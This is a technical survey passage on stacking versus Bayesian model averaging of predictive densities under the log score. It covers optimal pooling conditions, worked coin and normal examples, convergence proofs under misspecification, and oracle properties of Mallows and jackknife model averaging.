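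Algoet and Cover also point out that only the stocks' relative returns matter to the choice of portfolio, since a factor common to all the returns shifts every portfolio's expected log return equally. A best pool can therefore exist even when every pool has an expected log score of minus infinity. Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës (2023), in *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics*, give an example in which the truth is the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are far heavier than any normal distribution's. They compare mixtures of $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, where $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, by the expected difference between their log scores. The best mixture weights the two equally, although its KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

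### When one model is enough

Suppose that model 1 alone is the optimal pool. Then $p^*=p_1$, and the condition becomes a test on every rival:

$$E\left[\frac{p_j(Y)}{p_1(Y)}\right]\le 1\quad\text{for all }j\ne 1.$$

A model that passes this test is also the closest candidate to the truth. If another candidate's density differs from $p_1$, Jensen's inequality is strict, so that candidate has a strictly lower expected log score. BMA weights then concentrate on model 1 under the conditions of the previous section. Stacking weights also concentrate on model 1 if they converge to the optimal weights.

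The converse is false, because the closest candidate may fail the test. If two different models are equally close to the truth, both fail it, because the expected log ratio is zero and so the expected ratio exceeds 1 in either direction. The optimal pool therefore uses both, while BMA gives nearly all the weight to one of them at random.

The size of the lead that makes one model sufficient depends on how much the models' relative performance varies. Let $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ again be the mean and standard deviation of the log ratio $\log(p_1(Y)/p_2(Y))$. If the log ratio is normally distributed, then

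$$E\left[\frac{p_2(Y)}{p_1(Y)}\right]=\exp\left(-\Delta+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right),$$

and model 1 suffices exactly when $\Delta\ge\sigma^2/2$. The pair with $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$ is far from this threshold, since the expected ratio is $e^{0.49}$, or 1.63. With a million observations, BMA puts essentially all its weight on the first model, yet a pool of the two predicts better.

If model 1 is the truth, the expected ratio for a rival is $\int p_t(y)\,\frac{p_j(y)}{p_t(y)}\,dy$, which equals 1 when the rival gives no probability to outcomes that are impossible under the truth. The slope of $G$ towards the rival is then zero, so a small weight on the rival lowers $G$ only in proportion to the square of that weight. A true candidate always forms an optimal pool by itself. Geweke and Amisano therefore note that if the best pool of two models scores higher than either one, neither is true.

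### The coin solved

The pool of the two coin models gives heads a probability of $0.2+0.6w$, where $w$ is the weight on the high model. If the true probability $\pi$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the pool matches it at $w=(\pi-0.2)/0.6$, and no forecast can do better. For $\pi=0.6$ the optimal weight is 2/3. The expected ratio for the high model is then

$$0.6\times\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.4\times\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.8+0.2=1,$$

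and for the low model it is $0.2+0.8=1$, as the condition requires.

If the true probability is 0.9, no pool can reach it. The expected ratio of the low model's probability to the high model's is $0.9\times\frac14+0.1\times4=0.625$, which is below 1, so the optimal weight on the high model is 1. This leaves a shortfall of 0.037 nats per toss, the same as BMA's in the limit. The stacking and BMA targets coincide when the true probability is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, and differ in between.

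### Two normal candidates

Coin tosses have only two outcomes, which makes it easy for a pool to match the truth. Now let the candidates be $N(3,1)$ and $N(4,1)$ and the truth $N(3.4,s^2)$. The ratio of the second candidate's density to the first's is $e^{y-3.5}$, and its logarithm is normally distributed under the truth. The expected ratios are

$$E\left[\frac{p_{N(4,1)}}{p_{N(3,1)}}\right]=e^{-0.1+s^2/2},\qquad
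E\left[\frac{p_{N(3,1)}}{p_{N(4,1)}}\right]=e^{0.1+s^2/2}.$$

At $s^2=1$ the two ratios are $e^{0.4}=1.49$ and $e^{0.6}=1.82$. Both exceed 1, so neither model is optimal alone. The ratio on the left falls to 1 at $s^2=0.2$, and for $s^2\le 0.2$ the optimal pool is $N(3,1)$ alone. Changing $s^2$ doesn't change the mean of the truth or the gap $\Delta=0.1$ between the candidates' expected log scores.

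| Variance of the truth | Expected ratio of $N(4,1)$ to $N(3,1)$ | Optimal weight on $N(4,1)$ | Chance that $N(4,1)$ has the higher density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The variance matters because a little weight on $N(4,1)$ can gain much more than it can lose. Its density can be at most 100% below that of $N(3,1)$, but it can be many times higher for outcomes well above 3.5. When outcomes cluster tightly around 3.4, the ratio of the $N(4,1)$ density to the $N(3,1)$ density stays near its value at 3.4, which is 0.90, and any weight on $N(4,1)$ lowers the score. As outcomes spread out, large ratios become common enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

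Pooling also widens the forecast. A pool with weight $w$ on $N(4,1)$ has variance $1+w(1-w)$, which is never below 1, so if the truth has variance 0.1, pooling makes two overly wide forecasts even wider. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that, in general, a pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member, judged by where the outcomes fall within each forecast distribution. So no choice of weights can correct candidates that are all too wide. In one of their examples, the truth is standard normal and the candidates are normal with mean zero and variances 2, 3 and so on. The expected ratio of the density with variance 3 to the density with variance 2 is 0.89, so between these two the narrower gets all the weight.

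At $s^2=1$ both candidates have the correct variance, but pooling them still improves on either one. The optimal pool has mean 3.38 and variance 1.24. It is wider than the truth, but its mean is much closer to the true mean than $N(3,1)$'s is. Its shortfall against the truth is 0.011 nats, compared with 0.080 for $N(3,1)$ and 0.180 for $N(4,1)$. BMA converges to $N(3,1)$, so its shortfall is about seven times that of the optimal pool.

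### When a pool can equal the truth

No weighting can remove the remaining 0.011 nats. A pool has zero KL divergence from the truth only if it equals the truth. A mixture of different normals with variance 1 always has a variance above 1, so it cannot equal $N(3.4,1)$. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the eight such normals in one of their simulations.

Even with the best weights, a pool depends on how each model was fitted on its own. In an example from Geweke and Amisano, the next observation comes from $N(1,1)$ if the previous one was positive and from $N(-1,1)$ if it was negative. Both candidate models treat the data as independent normal draws with unknown variance. One restricts the mean to at least 1, and the other restricts it to at most −1.

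Each model is fitted to all the data on its own, so its pseudo-true variance is 3 instead of 1. Each scores about −1.974 per observation, and the optimal pool, which weights them equally, scores −1.866. Fitting the two jointly as a mixture brings both variances back to 1 and raises the score to −1.756. The true process scores −1.419 because it also uses the previous observation. In large samples, a jointly fitted mixture never has a lower expected log score than the best pool of the separately fitted models, because the mixture's possible parameters and weights include the pool's.

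### One best pool, many possible weights

The optimal pool is unique in the sense that any two optimal pools agree on every outcome that can occur. If they differed, their average would have an expected log score above the maximum, because the logarithm is strictly concave.

The weights need not be unique. Yao and colleagues point out that if the list contains two copies of a model, their total weight can be split between them in any proportion.

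The optimal weights may not be unique even when no two models are alike. Add a third coin model, which gives heads a probability of 0.5, and let the true probability be 0.6. Weights of 1/3 on the low model and 2/3 on the high model give the optimal pool, but so do weights of 2/3 on the new model and 1/3 on the high one. The new model's weight can be anything from 0 to 2/3. This happens because any three forecasts of a coin toss are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the other two. The optimal weights are unique whenever no candidate's density is a weighted sum of the others', with weights of either sign, over the outcomes that can occur. Similarly, Algoet and Cover find that the return on the best portfolio of stocks is always unique, though its composition may not be.

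When the optimal weights are not unique, the estimated weights have no single point to converge to as the sample grows, but the pool they produce still converges to a single limit.

### What the size of a weight means

When candidates make very different forecasts, weights equal to each model's probability of being the best for a random outcome are nearly optimal. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) shows this for large $L$, where models are called separable if, except on a small share of outcomes, the best model's density for the outcome is at least $e^L$ times every rival's. For coin models with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, $L=\log 99=4.6$. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.99 model is better on 60% of tosses and its optimal weight is 0.602. For models with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, $L$ is only 1.4, and the optimal weight on the 0.8 model is 0.667, which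 is further from 0.6. The approximation can fail for the two normal candidates because they overlap heavily. At small variances, $N(4,1)$ gets no weight even though it is the better model for about 40% of outcomes.

The same paper gives a lower bound on the best pool's gain over the best single model. With complete separation, the gain is at least about $L(1-\rho)-\log K$, where $\rho$ is the largest of the models' chances of being best. For the coin models at 0.01 and 0.99, the bound is 1.14 nats per toss, close to the actual gain of 1.18. For the models at 0.2 and 0.8, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, although the actual gain is 0.105. The bound is therefore informative mainly when the candidates disagree strongly and none is best most of the time.

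A model's weight also depends on which other models are available. In an example adapted from Geweke and Amisano, outcomes fall in region A or region B with equal probability, and each model's density is constant within a region.

| Forecast | Density in A | Density in B | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.151 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.151 |
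| Half model 2, half model 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.598 |

Model 1 has the best expected log score of the three, so BMA eventually gives it all the weight. Its weight in the optimal pool is zero, because its expected ratio to the equal mixture of the other two is $0.4/0.55=0.73$, which is less than 1. Dropping model 3 raises the optimal weight on model 1 from zero to 2/3. With only two candidates, the one with the higher expected log score always has positive weight.

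The reverse can also happen. Geweke and Amisano show that a model with positive weight may get zero weight when other models are removed from the list. A zero weight therefore does not mean that a model is poor.

A large weight also does not show that a model contributes much to the pool. In Geweke and Amisano's pool for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, three of the six models have positive weight. They removed each of these in turn and re-optimised the weights of the remaining models. Removing the model with the largest weight, 0.417, lowered the total log score the least, by 15.5 points. Removing the model with weight 0.319 lowered it by 19.5 points, and removing the one with weight 0.264 lowered it by 31.3. A model is easy to replace if the others can nearly reproduce its forecasts, whatever its weight. Equal weights on the three models scored only 0.8 points below the optimal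 weights, so even large errors in the weights need not lower the score much.

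## Proofs that stacking weights converge to the best combination

The expected log score $G(w)$ depends on the unknown true distribution, so an analyst cannot maximise it directly. Stacking instead maximises an estimate, the pool's average leave-one-out log score $\hat G_n(w)$.

The stacking weights converge to the optimal weights if $\hat G_n$ converges uniformly to $G$ over the simplex and $G$ has a single maximiser. A proof has to control two errors, which arise because $\hat G_n$ averages over $n$ observed outcomes instead of all possible ones and uses densities from models fitted to finite data.

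### Le and Clarke's theorem

Yao and colleagues rest their claim that stacking weights are asymptotically optimal mainly on a theorem of Le and Clarke. It holds the weights $w$ fixed and compares the leave-one-out score with the posterior expected score, which is the average score of the pool if the next observation comes from a predictive density $p(\tilde y\mid y)$:

$$\int \log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)\Big)\,p(\tilde y\mid y)\,d\tilde y\;-\;\hat G_n(w)\;\to\;0 .$$

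The convergence is in mean square, so the expected squared difference tends to zero. Le and Clarke trace the approximation to an apparent conjecture in Bernardo and Smith's textbook. Clyde and Iversen used it in 2013 to justify stacking posterior means, before a formal proof existed. Le and Clarke then proved it for squared error, absolute error and the log score, each for both Bayesian predictions and plug-in estimates.

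For the log score, the theorem has these main conditions:

- Each model's log predictive density at an outcome $\tilde y$ stays within a bound $B_k(\tilde y)$, whatever data the analyst fitted the model to. The fourth power of the bound that this implies for the pool's log density has a finite expectation.
- The densities are equicontinuous, which means that a small change in their argument produces a uniformly small change across the whole family. This applies to the model densities as functions of the explanatory variables and to the predictive densities as functions of the outcome.
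- The parameters and the explanatory variables lie in compact (closed and bounded) sets.

A normal model with variance one and a mean between $-A$ and $A$ illustrates the first condition. Its log density at $\tilde y$ is at least about $-(|\tilde y|+A)^2/2$, so the bound grows like $\tilde y^2/2$, and its fourth power has a finite expectation if the outcome has a finite eighth moment. If the mean is unrestricted, no bound exists, because data far from $\tilde y$ can make the predictive density at $\tilde y$ arbitrarily close to zero.

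The proof compares both quantities in the theorem with a third, the in-sample score, in which every model predicts $y_i$ after being fitted to all the data, including $y_i$. This splits the difference between them into two gaps, one between each quantity and the in-sample score.

A 1999 result of Stephen Walker and Eduardo Gutiérrez-Peña for individual models implies that the gap between the posterior expected score and the in-sample score converges to zero in probability. The fourth-moment condition strengthens this to convergence in mean square by preventing rare data sets with very large errors from dominating the average.

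The gap between the in-sample and leave-one-out scores vanishes because one observation hardly affects a model fitted to many. Under the model's own distribution, the predictive density at a given point is a martingale as data accumulate, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. By the martingale convergence theorem, it converges to a limit that is the same with or without $y_i$. The bound on the log densities extends this result to the average score. Le and Clarke give these steps in full for squared error and sketch the changes for the log score.

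The theorem covers only fixed weights, but stacking chooses its weights using the same scores. Convergence at each fixed choice of weights does not in general imply that the maximisers converge. Concavity closes this gap, but the theorem has a more serious one.

### The distribution behind the limit

Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, object that Le and Clarke take their limit under the marginal distribution that the candidates imply for the outcomes, not under the distribution that generated the data. The proof does average over data sets drawn from a mixture of the candidate models, weighted by their prior probabilities, and its $p(\tilde y\mid y)$ is the BMA prediction, which also averages over the candidates. A data set drawn from such a mixture comes from one of the candidates, so the proof covers a situation in which a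 candidate is true, although Le and Clarke present the theorem for M-complete problems.

The two coin models show that the approximation can fail otherwise. Suppose that the true probability of heads is 0.6. At a weight of 2/3 on the high model, the pool's leave-one-out score tends to −0.673 nats per toss. The posterior expected score of the same pool tends to −0.592, because BMA comes to predict heads with probability 0.8. The difference between the scores therefore tends to 0.081, not zero. The leave-one-out score is highest at the optimal weight of 2/3, while the posterior expected score is highest at the BMA weight of 1. Stacking finds the optimal weight here because it maximises the leave-one-out score, which differs from the posterior expected score in the theorem.

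The moment condition has the same weakness, since its expectation is also taken under the candidate models. Normal models with bounded means satisfy it whatever the real data are. But if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, the leave-one-out score of every pool of these models falls without limit.

The martingale argument also does not automatically hold under another distribution. It gives convergence with probability one under model $k$'s own distribution, and Le and Clarke extend this to the mixture, arguing that all the models have the same sets of probability zero. This can be true for a single observation, but it fails for infinite sequences. For example, the event that the share of heads tends to 0.2 has probability one under the low coin model and probability zero under the high one. Under misspecification, the convergence of each model's predictions therefore needs a separate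 proof.

### Convergence under the true distribution

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from $p_t$, which belongs to none of the $K$ candidates. Let $p_k$ again be the density of model $k$ at its pseudo-true parameter. Three assumptions are enough for a proof:

- Each posterior concentrates around a single pseudo-true parameter.
- At each outcome, the model's density is a bounded and continuous function of the parameter.
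- There is a bound $B(y)$ with finite expectation under $p_t$ such that $|\log p(y\mid\text{data},M_k)|\le B(y)$ for every model and every data set.

The third assumption resembles Le and Clarke's, but it takes the expectation under the true distribution and needs only a first moment.

**Replacing the fitted densities.** The pool with fitted densities $a_k$ and the pool with limiting densities $b_k$ satisfy

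$$\Big|\log\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k b_k}\Big|\;\le\;\max_k\Big|\log\frac{a_k}{b_k}\Big| ,$$

because the ratio of the two sums lies between the smallest and the largest of the individual ratios. The right side does not involve the weights, so one bound serves for the whole simplex. All $n$ observations play the same role in the leave-one-out score, so it suffices to examine one of them, $y_1$. It is independent of the data used to predict it. As those data accumulate, the posterior concentrates, the predictive density at $y_1$ tends to $p_k(y_1)$, and the log ratio tends to zero. The log ratio is never larger than $2B(y_1)$, so by dominated convergence its expectation tends to zero as well. The leave-one-out score therefore differs from

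$$\bar G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_w(y_i)$$

by an amount that vanishes at all weights together. Here $p_w$ is again the pool that gives the limiting densities $p_k$ the weights $w$.

For any fixed $w$, $\bar G_n(w)$ is an average of independent terms with finite expectation $G(w)$, so it converges to $G(w)$ by the law of large numbers.

**From the scores to the weights.** Take two candidates, and let $w^*$ be the only maximiser of $G$. For a small distance $\varepsilon$, $G$ is lower at $w^*-\varepsilon$ and $w^*+\varepsilon$ than at $w^*$. With enough data, the same is true of $\hat G_n$, because it converges to $G$ at all three points. Since $\hat G_n$ is concave, its maximiser, the stacking weight, must then lie within $\varepsilon$ of $w^*$. If $w^*$ is 0 or 1, it is enough to compare it with the neighbouring point inside $[0,1]$.

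For the coin with a true probability of 0.6, $G$ is highest at a weight of 2/3. It is 0.007 lower at a weight 0.1 below this and 0.008 lower at a weight 0.1 above it. Once the error in $\hat G_n$ is smaller than 0.0035 at all three weights, the stacking weight is within 0.1 of 2/3.

With more than two models, the proof compares $w^*$ with all weights at distance $\varepsilon$ from it, instead of with two neighbours. The same comparison works for the entire set because concave functions that converge at each point of the simplex to a continuous limit converge uniformly.

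The expected log score of the stacked pool then tends to that of the optimal pool. Each candidate alone is a pool that gives it weight one, so stacking is also asymptotically no worse than picking the best single model, as Yao notes. If several weight vectors are optimal, the stacking weights approach the set of optimal vectors by the same argument, and the stacked pool still converges.

The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. The bound $B$ does not exist for a normal model with an unrestricted mean, but the effect of replacing the fitted density still vanishes if the data have finite variance. The KL divergence does not have to be finite either. In the earlier example with Cauchy data, any two pools that give both normal models positive weight differ in log density by a bounded amount at every outcome, so average score differences still converge.

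The assumption that each model has a single pseudo-true parameter matters more. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of normal distributions with variance one and a mean that is at most −1 or at least 1, fitted to normal data with mean zero. The means −1 and 1 are equally close to the truth, and the posterior moves between them as data accumulate. Suppose the truth has variance one and the second candidate is $N(1,1)$. When the first model's posterior is near −1, the best pool gives each candidate half the weight. When it is near 1, the two candidates make the same prediction and the weights are arbitrary. Because the posterior keeps moving between the two means, neither the weights nor the pool converges.

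### Published results for each step

The individual steps are standard, but no published theorem appears to combine them for leave-one-out stacking of Bayesian predictive densities under the log score. Yao and colleagues describe choosing the weights as an M-estimation problem, meaning that the weights maximise a sample average, but do not work out the conditions.

The results of Berk and of Kleijn and van der Vaart cover the concentration of each posterior. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (2012) shows that if the prior puts enough probability near the best density in a misspecified model, the predictive densities, or their averages over successive sample sizes, converge to that density in expected log score. This is not enough for the first step of the argument, which requires convergence at the observed outcomes, not just in expectation.

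The closest results for the weights concern plug-in forecasts. Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, first estimate each model by maximising its own score and then choose the weights, without assuming that the pool can equal the truth. For the limits of such estimators, they cite a 1994 survey by Whitney Newey and Daniel McFadden. The survey also includes a convergence theorem for concave criteria whose maximiser is not on the boundary. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) includes a lemma that bounds the distance between two-step weights and their limit, which implies convergence. Zischke and colleagues score the models on the data used to fit them. With a fixed number of parameters, the average score differs from the leave-one-out average only by an amount of order $1/n$, so the weights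 have the same limit.

*Simulation-based stacking* (2023) proves convergence for a log-score criterion in a different application, combining several approximations to one posterior distribution with weights trained on simulated data. At each fixed weight, the criterion converges to a negative KL divergence plus a constant. The result on the weights assumes that the true density is a mixture of the components with uniquely determined weights, so it does not cover a pool that cannot match the truth.

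*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) allows this. It puts a prior on the parameters that govern the combination, assumes independent data from an arbitrary true distribution, and shows that the posterior concentrates at the combination with the smallest KL divergence if that combination is unique. A pool with constant weights is a limiting case of its combinations. But the result is about a posterior over weights, not the weights that maximise a leave-one-out score.

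*Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation* (Yu, Zhang and Liang, 2024) comes nearest to a full theorem for yes-or-no outcomes. Yu and colleagues choose weights by leave-one-out prediction under a general class of losses, and their theory covers both the case in which all candidates are wrong and the case in which at least one is right. They average estimates of a quantity such as a mean, which for most outcomes differs from averaging densities. For example, if two normal forecasts have different means, averaging the means gives one normal forecast, while averaging the densities gives a wider mixture. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1 and determines the whole distribution, so the two kinds of averaging are the same. The loss they use for such outcomes is also the log score, up to sign and scale, so their setting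 includes log-score stacking of plug-in forecasts.

### When a candidate is true

The argument also holds when one of the candidates is true. That candidate is then an optimal pool by itself, and its stacking weight tends to one unless another pool also equals the true distribution.

If the true probability of heads is 0.8, the high coin model is correct. The stacking weight on it is 1 when the observed share of heads is at least 0.8, which happens about half the time, and below 1 otherwise. For 100 tosses, a share of 0.76 is one standard deviation low and gives a weight of 0.93. As the number of tosses grows, the stacking weight converges to 1 but keeps falling below it, whereas the BMA weight on the low model shrinks exponentially.

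Similar theorems exist for squared error. *Optimal model averaging for single-index models with divergent dimensions* (2021) proves that the total cross-validated weight on correct models tends to one if the list has any, provided that the best average of the wrong models predicts badly enough for the data to tell them apart. Other theorems exclude lists that contain a correct model. For example, *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (2025) compares the risk of the estimated weights with the lowest attainable risk, but its assumptions fail when a candidate is correct because a benchmark in them is then zero.

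The total weight on correct models need not go to the simplest one. Take the earlier nested pair, the standard normal distribution and the larger model with an unknown mean, and let the data now be standard normal, so that both contain the truth. Write $w$ for the weight on the larger model and $Z=\sqrt n\,\bar y$, which has a standard normal distribution at every sample size. Expanding the leave-one-out score for large $n$ gives

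$$n\big(\hat G_n(w)-\hat G_n(0)\big)\approx w\,(Z^2-1)-\tfrac12\,w^2Z^2 .$$

The maximum is at $w=1-1/Z^2$ if $Z^2$ exceeds 1 and at $w=0$ otherwise. The larger model therefore gets no weight in about 68% of data sets and more than half the weight in about 16%, and these percentages do not change as the sample grows. The pool still converges, because the two models' means differ by only about $Z/\sqrt n$. BMA does converge to the smaller model here, at the slow polynomial rate for nested models. The stacking weights behave the same way for the uniform data of the earlier example, where both models are wrong.

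### The dispute over a true simple model

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, regard this failure to settle as a defect. They tested simple models on data that agree with them perfectly, using weights proportional to the exponential of each model's total leave-one-out score. In one example, all $n$ observations are successes. A general law gives every observation a success probability of 1, and a rival model puts a uniform prior on that probability. The rival predicts each held-out success with probability $n/(n+1)$, so its total score is $n\log\frac{n}{n+1}$, which tends to −1. The law's score is 0, so its weight tends to $e/(1+e)=0.731$ rather than 1 as $n$ grows. The rival's loss per observation shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so its total loss over $n$ observations does not shrink to zero.

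The limit in this example depends on the prior. Under a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, the law's weight falls towards 0.622, so each further success reduces the support for the law. In two other examples, a fair coin with exactly half heads and normal data with a sample mean of exactly zero, the limit is 0.731 under every prior considered.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that these weights are not stacking weights and that they do not recommend using them. In the example with the general law, stacking gives the law a weight of exactly 1 at every sample size, because the law predicts each observation better than its rival does. The same holds for the balanced coin. In the normal example, the expansion above also gives the simple model all the weight when $\bar y=0$.

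However, data rarely agree perfectly with a simple model, even when it is true. For standard normal data, the simple model's lead in total leave-one-out score is about $1-Z^2/2$, so in a large sample its weight under Gronau and Wagenmakers' rule is at most 0.731, with a median of about 0.68. Aki Vehtari guessed in an earlier blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, that data drawn from the true model would bring the weights closer to one half.

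Vehtari and colleagues also questioned whether the choice matters, since the two models soon make nearly the same predictions. They usually prefer the larger of nested models that predict equally well, once they have checked it, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty. They concede that stacking will not necessarily find the simplest of several models that share a limit. They also concede a more practical problem, which arises when the true success probability is slightly below 1. A sample can then easily consist only of successes, as 90% of samples of 100 do when the probability is 0.999. In that case stacking puts all the weight on the law, and the pool gives zero probability to a failure, which will eventually occur, so its expected log score is minus infinity. The convergence argument does not apply to a candidate that gives zero probability to a possible outcome, because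 its log density has no integrable bound.

The stacking weights recover once failures appear. After $f$ failures in a long series, the weight on the law is about $1/(f+1)$, and the pool's probability of another failure is close to the observed frequency, $f/n$. A single failure refutes the law and reduces its posterior probability to zero, but the law's stacking weight is still about one half.

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) applied stacking to a success probability with a uniform prior. They divided its range into three models, which restrict it to below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. After 10 successes in 20 trials, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, but its stacking weight is 0 and the outer models get one half each. The equal mixture of the outer models gives each left-out observation a probability of 0.498, and the middle model gives it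 0.479. The middle model does worse because leaving out a success leaves more failures than successes in the remaining data, which lowers its estimate of the success probability. The outer models' estimates hardly change, staying near the boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75.

This also happens in large, unbalanced samples. If the true probability is 0.5, an outer pair with suitable weights matches the observed frequency in almost every large sample. Moving weight from that pair to the middle model lowers the total leave-one-out score at a rate close to 1 nat per unit of weight. So the weight on the only model that contains the truth tends to zero, while the pool converges to the truth.

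Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that the stacked prediction is indistinguishable from BMA's and that stacking may be valuable when prediction is the main goal. Their aim, in mathematical psychology, is to measure the evidence for competing theories, and the example shows that stacking weights can badly mislead for that purpose. They add that critics of BMA are inconsistent when they say it makes no sense to assign probabilities to models that are all false but accept stacking, which uses posterior distributions over the parameter values inside those models. This objection does not affect the convergence proof, which uses the posterior only to fit each model. Plug-in estimates with the same limits would lead to the same pool.

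## Oracle results and the cost of many candidate models

The convergence proof does not show how much data stacking needs to come close to the optimal pool, or how that amount depends on the number of candidates $K$. Econometricians who average regressions and statisticians who study the aggregation of estimators have studied these questions, mostly for point predictions and squared error.

### The oracle property

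Let $\mu$ be the vector of true means of the $n$ outcomes, and let $\hat\mu(w)$ be the weighted average of the candidates' fitted means. The total loss is $L_n(w)=\lVert\mu-\hat\mu(w)\rVert^2$. Estimated weights $\hat w$ have the oracle property if

$$\frac{L_n(\hat w)}{\inf_w L_n(w)}\to 1\quad\text{in probability.}$$

The best weights are called the oracle because finding them requires knowing $\mu$. If the best loss per observation converges to a positive constant, as it does for a fixed list of wrong models, the ratio tends to one exactly when the excess loss per observation tends to zero. In that case, the oracle property is the squared-error counterpart of the convergence proved in the previous section. It is a stronger result when the list grows with the sample and the best loss per observation tends to zero, because the excess must then tend to zero faster.

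### Mallows and jackknife averaging

In 2007 Bruce Hansen proposed a way to average nested linear regressions fitted by least squares. If model $k$ has $p_k$ regressors, the weights minimise a criterion adapted from Colin Mallows:

$$C(w)=\lVert y-\hat\mu(w)\rVert^2+2\hat\sigma^2\sum_k w_kp_k,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the error variance. The residuals alone would favour large models, which fit part of the noise. The penalty corrects for this, and if the variance estimate is unbiased, the expected value of $C(w)$ is the expected total loss plus a constant.

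Hansen proved the oracle property under two restrictions: the weights had to be multiples of $1/N$ for a fixed $N$, and the best total loss had to grow without bound. In 2010 Alan Wan and co-authors allowed any weights on the simplex and models that are not nested, but their proof limits the list of candidates. Peng, Li and Yang (2023), in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*, show that both approaches can give up much of the benefit of averaging. For example, if the coefficients of successive orthogonal regressors fall like $1/j$ and the noise variance is 1, the best single model for 10,000 observations has about 100 regressors. Wan's condition requires the number of nested models to grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, which is about 22 at that sample size, so the list leaves out the best model. The loss per observation of the average then falls more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$, while choosing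 one model from the full list achieves $n^{-1/2}$. The average still counts as optimal because an oracle result only compares the estimated weights with other weights on the same list.

Peng and colleagues remove both restrictions for nested models whose coefficients do not decay too fast. They also prove that no procedure can match the best average if the list contains every subset of the regressors and the analyst knows nothing about which coefficients are large.

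Hansen and Jeffrey Racine replaced the penalty with leave-one-out prediction in 2012. Their method, jackknife model averaging, minimises $\lVert y-\sum_kw_k\tilde y_k\rVert^2$, where $\tilde y_k$ contains model $k$'s prediction of each outcome from a fit to the other observations. It needs no estimate of a common error variance, so it also suits data with unequal error variances. The method is stacking with squared error. Replacing the least-squares predictions with posterior means gives the Bayesian stacking that Clyde and Iversen proposed.

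### A theorem for Bayesian stacking of means

Zulj and colleagues use this correspondence to prove an oracle property for Bayesian stacking. In their Theorem 3.1 the outcomes come from a regression with infinitely many terms,

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^\infty z_{ij}\gamma_j+\varepsilon_i,$$

whose errors are uncorrelated, have mean zero and may differ in variance. Every candidate is a normal linear regression on the same $p$ explanatory variables, collected in a matrix $X$, with an error variance $\sigma^2$ taken as known. The candidates differ only in their priors: the coefficients in model $k$ have a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix $S_k$. The fitted means are $P_ky$, where $P_k=X(X^\top X+\sigma^2S_k^{-1})^{-1}X^\top$. The theorem has five assumptions:

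- The eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ stay between two constants, and $X^\top\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ stays bounded in probability.
- The largest diagonal entry of any $P_k$, which measures how much an outcome affects its own fitted value, is of order $1/n$.
- The errors have bounded fourth moments.
- The average squared true mean, $\mu^\top\mu/n$, stays bounded.
- $\xi_n^{-2}\sum_kR_k\to0$, where $R_k$ is the expected total loss of candidate $k$ alone and $\xi_n$ is the lowest expected total loss of any weighted average.

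Under these assumptions the stacking weights have the oracle property. In the proof, the total leave-one-out squared error equals $L_n(w)$ plus $\varepsilon^\top\varepsilon$ plus a remainder. The term $\varepsilon^\top\varepsilon$ is the same for all weights, so it does not affect which weights minimize the error. The remainder becomes negligible relative to the expected total loss, uniformly over the simplex.

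The fifth assumption is crucial. No single candidate can beat the best average, so $R_k\ge\xi_n$ for every $k$, and the expression in the assumption is at least $K/\xi_n$. The assumption therefore requires the best achievable total loss to grow without bound, and faster than the number of candidates. A correct least-squares regression with $p$ regressors has an expected total loss of $p\sigma^2$ at every sample size, so the theorem does not apply to a list that contains one. *Spatial weights matrix selection and model averaging for multivariate spatial autoregressive models* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a similar condition.

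The oracle property can fail in that case. Suppose one regressor matters and the candidates are the least-squares fit on it and a larger fit that adds a useless regressor. As in the earlier nested example, the stacking weight on the larger model does not converge to a constant. The smaller model alone has an expected total loss of $\sigma^2$. The random weight adds $0.33\sigma^2$ on average, so the ratio of expected losses stays near 1.33 however large the sample. The excess per observation is $0.33\sigma^2/n$, so the stacked prediction still converges.

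Weaker guarantees still hold when some candidate models are correct. *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* shows that the averaged coefficients then converge as fast as those of the lasso, a standard penalised regression.

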